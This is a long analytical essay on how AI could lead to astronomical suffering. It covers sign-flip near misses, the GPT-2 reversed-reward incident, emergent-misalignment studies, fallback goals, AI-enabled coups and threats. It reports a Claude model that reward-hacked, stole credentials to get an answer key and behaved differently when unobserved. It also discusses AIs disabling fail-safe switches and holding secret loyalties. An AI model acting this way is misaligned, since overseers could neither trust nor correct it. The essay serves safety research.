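Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will by default contain only a millionth as much suffering as it would be possible to create. Call the maximum *M*. At best, an AI that cares about suffering prevents all of the default amount, which is 10⁻⁶*M*. But if its goal is reversed, which has probability *q*, suffering rises from 10⁻⁶*M* to *M*. The expected change in suffering from giving the AI this concern is therefore

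*q* × (*M* − 10⁻⁶*M*) − (1 − *q*) × 10⁻⁶*M* = (*q* − 10⁻⁶) × *M*.

Expected suffering is higher than the default if *q*, the chance of reversal, is more than one in a million. If *q* were one in 100,000, expected suffering would be ten times the default.

The same reasoning gives a very different answer for something rare that people want more of, such as paperclips. Most futures contain few paperclips, so an AI with the goal of making them could add a great many, while reversing its goal would remove very few.

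The one-in-a-million threshold comes from the assumed default level of suffering. If the future would otherwise contain 1% of the maximum suffering, the chance of reversal would have to exceed 1% before concern for suffering did more harm than good. The calculation also assumes that the concern works perfectly unless it is reversed. If it prevented only half of the default suffering, the threshold would be half as high. Tomasik still suspects that concern for suffering is quite positive, at least among people who might research problems like this one, but he is less sure about explicitly writing it into an AI.

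The probability of astronomical suffering barely reflects this danger, because even a millionth of the suffering possible around a single star would be astronomical. The default future and the reversed one would both count, although the reversed one is a million times worse. Comparing near misses with other routes to astronomical suffering therefore requires comparing amounts of suffering as well as probabilities.

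### Near-miss risk rises before it falls

Tomasik expects the risk of a near miss to be highest somewhere between no alignment research and perfect alignment. If nobody did any alignment research and the result was an AI that maximized paperclips, the risk would be practically zero because the AI's goals would be far from human ones. The risk would also be zero if alignment were perfect.

These invented figures show what that means for extinction, on the assumption that better alignment steadily lowers the chance that AI kills everyone:

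| Level of alignment | Extinction risk | Near-miss risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% |
| One quarter | 30% | 3% |
| Half | 20% | 4% |
| Three quarters | 10% | 3% |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% |

Up to the halfway point, progress reduces extinction risk and increases near-miss risk. Beyond it, progress reduces both.

This also determines how the two outcomes are correlated for someone who doesn't know how good alignment will be. Suppose that extinction and near misses are independent at any given level of alignment. Someone who thinks "none" and "half" are equally likely gives extinction a 30% chance, a near miss 2% and both together 0.4%. If the two were independent overall, the chance of both would be 0.6%, so they are negatively correlated. Someone who thinks "half" and "perfect" are equally likely gives extinction a 10% chance, with the same 2% for a near miss and 0.4% for both. Independence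 would imply 0.2%, so the correlation is positive.

Tomasik doesn't say which side of the peak humanity is on. He thinks people worried about near misses can probably do more good by studying how to avoid them than by trying to speed up or slow down alignment research as a whole.

Tomasik also doubts that near misses account for most of the total risk of suffering. An AI that built unhappy minds by mistake might share enough human values to avoid the worst agony, such as torture or being eaten alive. A paperclip maximizer would have no such values limiting what happened in its simulations. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand sentience so badly that they created far less of it than an aligned AI would, and perhaps less suffering too. But a reversed goal would be so terrible that even a small chance of it could make near misses the most dangerous case. He has no firm opinion on which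 consideration is stronger.

### Whether better aim is always safer

Steven Byrnes, in an exchange with Michael St Jules about AI safety work, distinguished three grades of alignment. An aligned AI tries to do what a human wants it to try to do, a distorted one tries to do something weirdly and vaguely related to that, and a random one tries to do something completely unrelated. Byrnes thinks that obvious techniques, which any developer would try, are enough to get from random to distorted but not from distorted to aligned. If so, developers will take AI past the harmless random grade out of self-interest, and safety research is needed only for the step from distorted to aligned.

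His dartboard analogy leads to the same curve as Tomasik's. Missing the board is harmless, but some areas on it are terrible to hit. A wild thrower mostly misses the board, a somewhat better one hits the bad areas more often, and an expert rarely hits them. Byrnes expects everyone to hit the board anyway, so he thinks better aim reduces the risk of suffering.

St Jules wasn't convinced. He sees a continuum from random to aligned, and "distorted" could describe every point between the ends. Safety work might increase the risk of suffering near the random end by making the AI more interested in sentient minds, and he asks why it wouldn't do the same near the aligned end. A better aligned AI might create many more sentient beings and have more to lose in conflicts with others. Byrnes would need to name a specific obstacle in alignment beyond which the effect reverses.

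St Jules is right that the three grades don't show where the risk peaks. He also gives good reason to doubt that perfect alignment would prevent all suffering. Near-miss risk would be zero by definition, but even a mostly happy future can contain astronomical suffering if it is big enough. However, this doesn't show that the risk keeps rising all the way to perfect alignment. As alignment improves, the AI makes fewer mistakes about the minds it creates, and that could outweigh the growth in their number.

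Byrnes agrees that an AI with the full range of human values brings two dangers that other designs might avoid: sign errors and threats from other AIs. But he thinks safety research includes asking whether anyone should build such an AI, and researchers might conclude that nobody should. St Jules replies that studying this question is hard to separate in practice from helping someone build one, since research on how AI can learn values could help somebody attempt it later, whatever the researchers conclude. He considers random bit flips unlikely and easy to avoid, and worries more about trade-offs that nobody has worked through.

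### How much information a hell requires

One forum commenter argues that the difficulty of alignment protects against hell. Alignment, on this view, means putting human preferences into an AI bit by bit. A good world is complicated, and describing it takes many thousands of bits. A hell has the same description with the sign reversed, so it takes about as many. Developers with tools good enough to specify a hell could almost certainly specify a good world instead, while those without such tools would produce an AI with more or less random preferences, which would kill everyone quickly and painlessly. People could produce a hell by accident only within a very narrow range of technical ability.

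If a complete description of a good world takes *K* bits, a description of its exact opposite takes at most *K* + *c* bits, where *c* is the few bits needed to encode the instruction to reverse it. Random bits would match a particular *K*-bit description with probability 2^(−*K*). For *K* = 1,000, that is about one in 10^301, so the exact opposite of a good world would practically never arise by chance.

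But an AI that already contains the description of a good world needs only *c* more bits to specify a hellish one. The argument is therefore less reassuring the closer alignment is to success, and near misses happen when it has nearly succeeded. Terrible futures also don't have to be exact opposites of good ones. A universe of severely depressed minds would be easier to specify than a flourishing civilization, because the description could leave out friendship, art and justice.

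The commenter admits that the conclusion depends on a pessimistic view of alignment. Some researchers expect rough alignment to be enough to stop AI from killing everyone, and the commenter thinks these researchers should assign hell more than a negligible probability. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that failed training leaves an AI with random preferences, which experiments on language models have begun to test.

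### A reversed sign in GPT-2

OpenAI had an actual sign error in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue passages of text in a particular style. People compared possible continuations, and from their choices a second model learned to predict how much people would like a text. GPT-2 then practiced getting high scores. To keep its language natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so it was meant to maximize

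score − β × drift,

where β sets how heavily drift counts.

While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the score. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the model sought the lowest-rated text while keeping its language natural. The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues call the result "maximally bad output". They were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggest that allowing any human rater to halt the process could have prevented it.

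The incident is a small example of a near miss. The output was bad instead of meaningless because most of the system worked, including the part that kept the text coherent. The incident shows that a sign error can get past competent developers, at least for one night, but it is little help in estimating how likely such an error is in a powerful AI. This model could only write short passages, and its developers could correct the bug and start again. If an AI could prevent people from switching it off, its developers would not get a second chance, but they would also have had far more reason to test it beforehand.

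### Narrow training that produces broad malice

Language models that learn one narrow kind of bad behavior sometimes behave badly on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 they had registered in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

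In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

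Wang and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model and found a pattern of activity that responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. They named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. They suggest that the model learns to play many characters from its original training text. Training on bad advice would then strengthen the villains, because they are more likely to give it, and the model would behave badly in other ways too.

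Experiments in two 2026 papers support parts of this account. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* tested three models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, on 168 questions outside those subjects, with eight answers to each. The misalignment rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues strengthened individual internal features in aligned models and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

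Nadaf tried to identify a harmful persona in a model before any bad training. He had the 14-billion-parameter model read identical responses, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking that difference throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results come from a single model, and the blocking also stopped it from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on.

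Researchers disagree about whether the models really take on an evil character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how similar the original model's internal activity on each question was to its activity on the training examples. The further a question was from those examples, the less evil the retrained model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. Models simply told to act evil did not consistently show this pattern. Rewriting advice as code with the same content also cut misalignment sharply.

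Li and colleagues also found no single internal direction that represents misalignment in every model. When they took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced them to 1.3%.

It is also unclear how robust the effect is. In Nadaf's own training runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the original finding. Wang and colleagues almost completely reversed the misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which calls the phenomenon considerably more brittle than earlier work implies, attributes an equally quick recovery in its own experiments largely to differences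 in response length. After length was corrected for, its models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### What these experiments imply about near misses

The strongest lesson is that a flawed training process need not leave an AI with random goals. Researchers on both sides of the dispute about evil characters find that what a model has already learned affects how it goes wrong, and the results can look like human malice. This supports Byrnes's expectation that a failed attempt at alignment will still produce goals somewhat close to the intended ones, at least for AI that learns from human writing.

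It also weakens the information argument. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a numerical reward for each answer. These rewards convey far less information than thousands of written examples, yet rewarding wrong answers still made the model broadly misaligned. They infer that such misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. Describing a villain from scratch would take a great many bits, but selecting one that the model already represents may take very few. Developers could therefore get a malicious AI without tools precise enough to specify a hell in full. Good characters should also take few bits to select, so this doesn't make malice more likely than kindness.

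The experiments are much less informative about astronomical suffering. Most of the misaligned answers give harmful or illegal advice, which is far from a lasting wish to make others suffer. If Li and colleagues are right, the malice also weakens on prompts unlike the training data, whereas an AI that maximized −*V* would do so on every prompt. The researchers also trained their models on bad material deliberately. The GPT-2 incident is closer to a near miss in Tomasik's sense, which comes from training that is almost entirely right.

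Other flaws produce other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 kinds of tasks in which it could cheat. In later simulated tests, it stole credentials and attacked outside organizations' systems to get an answer key, but it appeared aligned when there was no grader. It seemed to pursue high scores even when doing so would harm people. Such ruthlessness makes an AI takeover more likely, but any suffering would be a byproduct.

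Because ruthlessness differs from malice, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* studies how traits such as sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness arise in language models. If AI turns out misaligned, the center's researchers would rather it were indifferent to people than actively malicious.

### Keeping AI designs away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposes keeping AI designs far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death, meaning an outcome worse than an AI that quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips. An AI that maximizes *V* violates this principle even if it works perfectly, because one small change would make it maximize −*V*.

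He applies the principle only to these worst outcomes because he thinks developers cannot stay far away from ordinary catastrophes. A small change could make anything powerful enough to save the world destroy it instead. Developers can only try to prevent that change, much as the makers of a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 try to prevent it from displaying −34. Far fewer possible AIs seem likely to cause fates worse than death, since an AI with most simple goals would merely kill everyone. Developers may therefore be able to stay far away from those AIs.

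An obvious fix is to give the AI a harmless event to avoid above all else. Yudkowsky imagines doing this by adding a second term, *W*, to *V*. In his example, the event is the existence of a piece of paper with a particular long string of characters on it. If something reversed the AI's goal, the AI would cover the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. Anyone threatening the AI would also threaten to make the paper instead of threatening torture.

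He explains that this would fail because the AI would realize that nobody would create those pieces of paper if its goal didn't single them out. The easiest way to prevent their creation would be to leave *W* out of the next version of itself, which would remove the decoy. The designers could instead choose a harmless event that would happen at least once anyway, so that the AI had a reason to keep *W*. But they would have to weight it carefully, or the AI would neglect everything else to prevent that event.

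Yudkowsky prefers that an early AI never contain a full description of human values, especially the parts that identify what people dislike more than death. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. If it learned from examples labeled by people, they would label death and everything worse than death simply as "bad". Reversing its goal might then be deadly, but the AI would have no information about which deadly outcomes were the cruelest. This could matter because, in the GPT-2 incident, the raters' instructions had singled out one kind of text for very low scores, and the reversed model produced that kind of text.

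Two readers of Arbital, a website that hosts the proposal, raised objections. One points out that an AI with a single label for death and everything worse would have no reason to choose extinction over a hell if it had to choose between them. It would also refuse to help a severely ill person who was begging to die. The other doubts that anyone can learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, because values are comparisons. To find out how much someone wants to be free of pain, you have to compare that with being in pain.

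The second objection has become more serious since Yudkowsky wrote his proposal, which he last updated in 2017. Language models now learn from much of what people have written, including detailed accounts of cruelty, so developers can no longer count on an AI not knowing what people dread most. They can still try to keep that knowledge out of its goals. Nadaf's blocking experiment is a small step in that direction, although the blocking also stopped the model from learning its task. When he edited models after training instead, the misaligned tendency survived.

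Separation could also increase other kinds of suffering. An AI that doesn't distinguish torment from other bad outcomes is unlikely to notice if its own workers or simulations are in torment. Strict limits on side effects might offset this by preventing the AI from creating many workers or simulations. Without such limits, separation would reduce the risk from near misses but increase the risk from indifference.

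### Fallback goals

Separation can make a failure less terrible without making it less likely. Gloor recommends this "fail-safe" approach to AI safety more generally, because avoiding very bad outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* explains how engineers distinguish fail-safes from redundancy. A backup generator provides redundancy because it does the same job if the main supply fails, while a fire suppression system is a fail-safe because it limits the damage once something has gone wrong.

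As a fail-safe, developers could give the AI a second, much simpler goal to pursue if the main one failed certain checks, for instance if the AI planned to create minds that would beg to die. This fallback goal would only need to lead to a future with little suffering, not to a good one, so it would be easier to specify than human values, though not trivial. Maximizing paperclips would be a poor choice if the AI's workforce could suffer. A better goal would be one that the AI could complete quickly, with few resources and without creating any minds.

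Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near miss has a 4% chance and that the checks catch three quarters of near misses in time. A working fallback would then reduce the chance of near-miss suffering from 4% to 1%. It might not improve human survival, because the AI could already have killed everyone or could do so while pursuing the fallback. In that case the fallback would reduce the risk of suffering without changing the risk of extinction, so people could support it without agreeing on whether extinction makes suffering more or less likely.

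The checks work only if the error in the main goal doesn't affect them too. If a sign error also reversed the checks, the AI would switch to its fallback only when nothing was wrong. An AI that acts to preserve its main goal would also have a reason to disable the switch. Developers could test the mechanism by deliberately introducing faults into weaker systems, but the results would apply to powerful systems only if both fail in the same ways.

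## Suffering under human control of AI

If alignment succeeds completely, AI does what the people in charge of it want. Some people enjoy hurting others, some believe their enemies deserve to suffer, and many more give little thought to beings they never see. Such AI would let them all act on a far larger scale, so astronomical suffering could happen even if humans survive and stay in control.

### Cruel and fanatical rulers

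Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, begin with the personalities of past dictators. Hitler ordered that the hanging of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 be filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film over and over. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent if they show extreme levels of at least some of four traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (manipulating others with no concern for morality). Such people may be overrepresented among leaders, because these traits often come with a craving for power and can help people gain it.

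A sadistic dictator today needs guards to carry out torture and can hurt only people who already exist. Obedient AI could replace the guards, and computers able to run conscious minds could supply any number of victims. Althaus and Baumann imagine that Hitler or Stalin, given such AI and a way to upload his own mind, might have come to control Earth and eventually the observable universe, with nobody left to keep his sadism in check.

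The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability or extremist ideology may explain more of that harm than personality does. They also name autocrats whose policies were relatively beneficial, such as Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore. Such examples fit their view that a ruler's character matters greatly when nobody can overrule the ruler, but there are too few cases to establish it.

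A ruler doesn't have to enjoy cruelty to inflict it. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Fanatics of this kind may think it good in itself that their enemies suffer. To find out how common such views are, the researchers behind the essay surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analyzed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They looked for people who gave all three of these answers:

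- If hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever.
- The most evil people should feel unbearable pain forever.
- At least 1% of humanity deserves this.

Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan did so, and between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

The researchers warn against taking these figures at face value. The questions were abstract, the online samples weren't representative, and many people contradicted themselves from one question to the next. Respondents also face no consequences for agreeing with a statement in a survey. But even if the true share were a tenth as large, it would still be about one person in a hundred.

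Some AI researchers hope to align AI with what people would want after careful reflection, which might soften a ruler's wishes but may not work on fanatical or malevolent people. After reflecting, a fanatic might wish to be more devout rather than more open-minded, and *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* notes that some malevolent people endorse their own malevolence and see empathy as weakness.

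### How a tyranny could become permanent

Dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) how AI could end that dependence, even in established democracies. A head of state could staff the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to them personally. Those systems would build the same loyalty into each new generation they designed, until the army was using systems with that loyalty. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into military robots. Controlling part of the army might be enough, since a few battalions have sometimes carried out a successful coup by stopping other forces from intervening.

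Much of the same technology would help a ruler stay in power:

| What has ended or restrained tyrannies | How advanced AI could weaken it |
|---|---|
| The ruler dies. | Life extension or uploading lets the ruler live indefinitely. |
| Soldiers, officials or workers refuse to cooperate. | Robots and AI systems do their jobs. |
| The population rebels. | AI watches everyone and detects resistance early. |
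| A foreign power invades. | New weapons, or the distances of space, make defense much easier than attack. |

Rebellions have rarely brought down the worst regimes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and that foreign armies defeated the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Death has been the most dependable check on such rulers because even well-guarded rulers eventually die.

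But immortality alone wouldn't make a regime permanent. Suppose an immortal dictator still has a 5% chance of losing power each decade for reasons other than death. The chance of ruling for 1,000 years is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI reduces the chance of losing power to 0.1% per decade, the chance of ruling that long is about 90%. A permanent tyranny therefore requires nearly all the checks in the table to fail together. Hutchinson notes that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring a lot of new technology very quickly. But a dictator who controlled the AI that invented the technology would have much less to fear from it.

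A tyranny that ruled many stars for a few centuries could cause more suffering than has occurred in all of Earth's history, so astronomical suffering doesn't require a permanent one.

### Competition that nobody can stop

Astronomical suffering could also happen if power were spread too widely for anyone to stop a harmful race. Bostrom, whom Sotala and Gloor quote, describes a world in which most minds are uploads that work constantly. Nobody knows whether happy uploads would be the most productive under all conditions, and anxious or unhappy ones might get more done. The economist Robin Hanson expects such minds to work most of the time but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his forecast depends on productivity and well-being happening to coincide.

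A small growth advantage would be enough for companies that mistreat their digital workers to outgrow those that don't. Imagine two companies of equal size. One treats its digital workers well and grows 10% a year, while the other makes them miserable and grows 11%. After 100 years the second company has about 71% of their combined business, and after 500 years it has about 99%. Humans might control the AI equally well in both companies, but the owners of the first would have a shrinking share of the economy.

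Even if every owner would prefer happy workers, each may be afraid to be the first to accept lower output. Sotala and Gloor compare this to military spending. Nearly everyone would be better off if all countries halved their armies and spent the money on infrastructure, but no country has a reason to go first. Obedient AI doesn't solve this problem, because each owner's AI would help that owner compete.

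People sometimes cope with bad conditions better than outsiders expect. Sotala and Gloor cite research in which slum dwellers reported being satisfied with many parts of their lives. But that research mainly measured how people judge their lives rather than how much distress they feel. Companies designing digital workers could also select for any trait that made them productive, including an inability to adapt to misery.

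Rules on the treatment of workers would end the race if everyone had to follow them. Enforcing the rules would require an authority that could inspect every large computer. Such an authority could make tyranny easier unless its powers were narrow and people outside it could hold it to account.

### Neglect of animals and digital minds

Factory farming shows how large-scale suffering can arise without anyone wanting it. Farmers adopted it because it produces meat cheaply, and most customers never see the animals. Something similar could happen to digital minds. A company might develop a digital worker that does its job well, then make a million copies of it. Customers would notice only the low price. Nobody has a reliable test for whether the copies suffer, and the company would lose money if it investigated and found that they do. The workers couldn't vote, and their makers could train them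 not to complain. AI that obeys humans wouldn't correct this unless its users asked it to.

Entertainment could do as much harm as work. Sotala and Gloor describe huge online games with sentient characters who exist only so that players can hurt them. A player of today's games may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If a billion people each played against 10,000 sentient opponents, there would be 10¹³ victims, over a thousand times today's human population. The players might think of these victims as just graphics.

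Good government protects less against neglect than against tyranny. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes less than 3% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to democracies. That count excludes factory farming, which democracies practice on a vast scale, even though the paper calls it arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time.

In the discussion of the essay, a sociologist objected that liberal states can do great harm too, citing Western support for the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66. A co-author blamed fanatical anti-communism and replied that democracies commit atrocities by violating their own safeguards, often in secret. That may be a fair answer about Indonesia, but it doesn't work for factory farming, which is mostly legal and publicly known. Elections and courts protect those who can use them or whom enough voters care about,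 and digital minds might not be in either group.

### Sharing out space without rules

An equal distribution of power can also go badly. Sotala and Gloor's example is a superintelligence that gives every person their own territory, with no rules about what happens there. They cite an estimate that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If a typical galaxy has about 100 billion stars, each of today's eight billion people would get more than a hundred million stars, enough for a single sadist to create astronomical suffering.

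Suppose one person in a thousand would use their share of resources for torture. Equal division would then devote about a thousandth of all resources to torture, and astronomical suffering would be nearly certain. If one person chosen at random received everything instead, the chance of astronomical suffering would be one in a thousand, but the suffering would be about a thousand times larger. The expected amount of suffering is the same in both cases. However, rulers aren't chosen at random. If malevolent people were 20 times as likely as others to win absolute power, the expected amount would be roughly 20 times as large under a single ruler as under equal division.

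A ban on torture, if enforced, would prevent most of this suffering and require almost no sacrifice from anyone else. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers a future in which fanatics permanently hold 1% of the accessible universe, and gives several reasons why their neighbors might leave them alone. Attackers could suffer heavy losses. North Korea has survived for decades partly because it can threaten enormous damage to anyone who intervenes. People might also regard intervention as a form of colonialism, value autonomy more than the relief of distant suffering, or doubt that digital victims can suffer at all.

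### Would technology remove the reasons for cruelty?

West, whose argument Sotala and Gloor discuss, thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They tolerate cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want and give it up when they find an easier way. Industrial machines reduced the demand for slaves, and meat grown from cells could end factory farming if it became cheaper. West accepts that efficiency could also increase suffering, as it might in games with sentient characters.

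A similar argument applies to dictators. Tom Davidson writes in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that malevolent people often do harm to gain something. Someone who already ruled the world and had every material comfort would have less to gain, and might behave better once securely in power.

These are good reasons to expect less suffering caused by laziness and ambition. They don't apply to people who want suffering for its own sake, because technology would make it easier for them to cause it. Neglect falls somewhere in between. If it is easy to design workers that don't feel pain, even a small number of people who care might persuade the rest to require it. That is an advantage over a future run by an indifferent AI, where there might be nobody to persuade.

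Carl Shulman offers another reason for optimism, which Sotala and Gloor also report. A rich civilization might devote some of its computers to producing as much pleasure or as much suffering as possible per unit of energy. If the two are equally easy to produce, even a slight preference for kindness would lead to more happiness than suffering overall. But the suffering could still be astronomical. If 1% of the computers around a single star ran blissful minds and 0.01% ran minds in agony, the blissful minds would outnumber the others by a hundred to one. Yet if those computers could run 10²⁵ minds in total, 10²¹ would be in agony.

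### What successful alignment makes possible

These routes to suffering all require humans to stay in control, so none of them can occur if humans go extinct. They also require the kind of alignment that would prevent an AI takeover. Whether alignment lowers or raises the risk of suffering depends on who ends up in control.

In an earlier invented example, human control had a probability of 60% and a suffering rate of 5%. That 5% could be an average of two very different situations. Suppose that accountable governments make up 50 of the 60 percentage points and have a suffering rate of 2%, while unaccountable rulers make up the other 10 and have a rate of 20%. AI without humans keeps its rate of 8%. Moving one percentage point of probability then has these effects:

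| From | To | Change in extinction risk (points) | Change in suffering risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without humans | Accountable government | −1 | −0.06 |
| AI without humans | Unaccountable ruler | −1 | +0.12 |
| Unaccountable ruler | Accountable government | 0 | −0.18 |

With these numbers, preventing a human takeover reduces the risk of suffering three times as much as replacing an AI takeover with accountable government, but it does not reduce the risk of extinction.

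The result depends on the assumption that an unaccountable ruler is more likely to cause astronomical suffering than an AI that has outlived humanity. Davidson leans toward thinking that human takeover would be worse, because people willing to seize the world are more likely than others to be malevolent, and humans are more prone to sadism and revenge than an AI that developers had trained to be kind. He acknowledges that an AI takeover would suggest that this training had failed, and that future systems may learn mostly from rewards for completing tasks.

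His comparison is strongest for deliberate cruelty. An indifferent AI could still create workers that suffer, but so could a human dictator, who might also want to punish people.

### Whether human takeover leads to AI takeover

Concentrated power could also make an AI takeover, and with it human extinction, more likely. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, Bella suggests that a totalitarian ruler might hand more and more control to AI to stay in power. If that AI were misaligned, it could take over sooner and with less resistance. Althaus and Baumann write that malevolent people tend to take more risks, so one in charge of an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs.

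Readers of *AI-enabled coups* disagreed about the overall effect. One argued that a human takeover would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. If a human takeover destroyed only 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroyed nearly all of it, a human takeover would be better in expectation whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%.

Another participant replied that attempting a coup with AI would be very dangerous in itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI with enough power to overthrow a government, and they couldn't get many people to supervise it because most people would oppose the plot. If the AI did hand power to the plotters, that would be encouraging evidence that it was aligned, but it might only be using them as a front while it gathered more power. A race with other countries could also continue.

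The first reader's calculation also can't represent a dictatorship worse than an empty universe, because it measures both takeovers by how much of a good future they destroy. For someone concerned about suffering, a human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover even if it reliably prevented one.

Some precautions address both the risk of a human coup and the risk of an AI takeover. Auditors who search AI systems for secret loyalties to a person could also find hidden goals of the AI's own, and strong security would make it harder for anyone to tamper with an AI's loyalties or goals. Other measures might reduce one risk but increase the other. For example, if a government rushed its own AI project because it feared a coup, an AI takeover could become more likely.

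### The shift in attention toward power concentration

People who work on these risks have become more concerned about human takeover. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in the field, surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

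The survey also asked whether the field should put more or fewer resources into particular problems, on a scale from −2 to +2. For AI-enabled human takeover, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more, and the mean was +0.78. For takeover by misaligned AI, the mean was −0.14, a slight lean toward fewer resources that came almost entirely from respondents who expected that AI would not be able to do nearly all jobs until after 2032.

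We can infer little about suffering from the 25% figure because it combines extinction with disempowerment. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% and thought disempowerment might not even be bad. It's also unclear whether a permanent human dictatorship counts toward the figure, since most people would have lost control of the future but one human would not.

A critic argued that the organizers had invited people who largely agreed with each other and represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Prominent members of the community had also circulated memos in favor of more work on human takeover. One organizer replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the attendees themselves had voted for the popular ones.

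The critic also found the question about resources confusing. Anyone who thought of a fixed budget had to give some problems a negative score, so −0.14 doesn't mean respondents had stopped worrying about misaligned AI. MacAskill, commenting on Hutchinson's post, estimates that misaligned AI still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labor as AI-enabled concentration of human power. In his own survey of just 16 people at the summit, concentration of power ranked first and misaligned AI second.

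Hutchinson gives three developments that could justify the shift. Alignment looks more promising than some people expected, since today's AI can work out what people want from a short, vague request. AI is also progressing slowly enough for people who want to seize power to see the opportunity and plan, but too fast for governments to adapt. The US government also seems less respectful of the separation of powers, and more opposed to AI safety laws, than she would have expected at such a time.

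She isn't sure how much weight these reasons deserve. Upheavals at OpenAI made AI leaders' pursuit of power more vivid, which could have changed how people felt more than it changed their evidence. Campaigners also find it easier to build a broad coalition against concentrated power than against extinction, which many people still find implausible. She still thinks extinction is unusual in how predictably it affects the distant future.

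In the same discussion, Matthew Rendall suggested that growing concern about suffering risks might explain the shift. Hutchinson doubted this because people in her community were already discussing those risks before 2015. But her first explanation for the shift was that alignment is going better than expected. That is also a reason to worry more about suffering under human control, because a cruel ruler can use AI on an astronomical scale only if the AI obeys.

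## Threats and conflict between powerful agents

A cruel ruler wants the suffering they create, but someone who threatens to create suffering may not care about it at all, as long as somebody else does. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat great numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out her threat, the animals suffer. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

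A powerful AI could make the same kind of threat using digital minds it creates for that purpose. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AIs in conflict might use suffering as a tactic even if none of them has suffering as a goal.

### The threat as a game

A threatener announces that it will create suffering unless its target gives it something. The target then yields or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat.

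Suppose the threatener gains 10 if the target yields, pays 2 to carry out a refused threat, and gets 0 if it never makes one. If it expects the target to yield with probability *p*, its expected gain from threatening is

10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 2.

This is positive only if *p* is above 1/6. If the threatener estimates *p* correctly, the outcomes are:

| Chance that the target yields | Expected gain from threatening | Does it threaten? | Chance that suffering follows |
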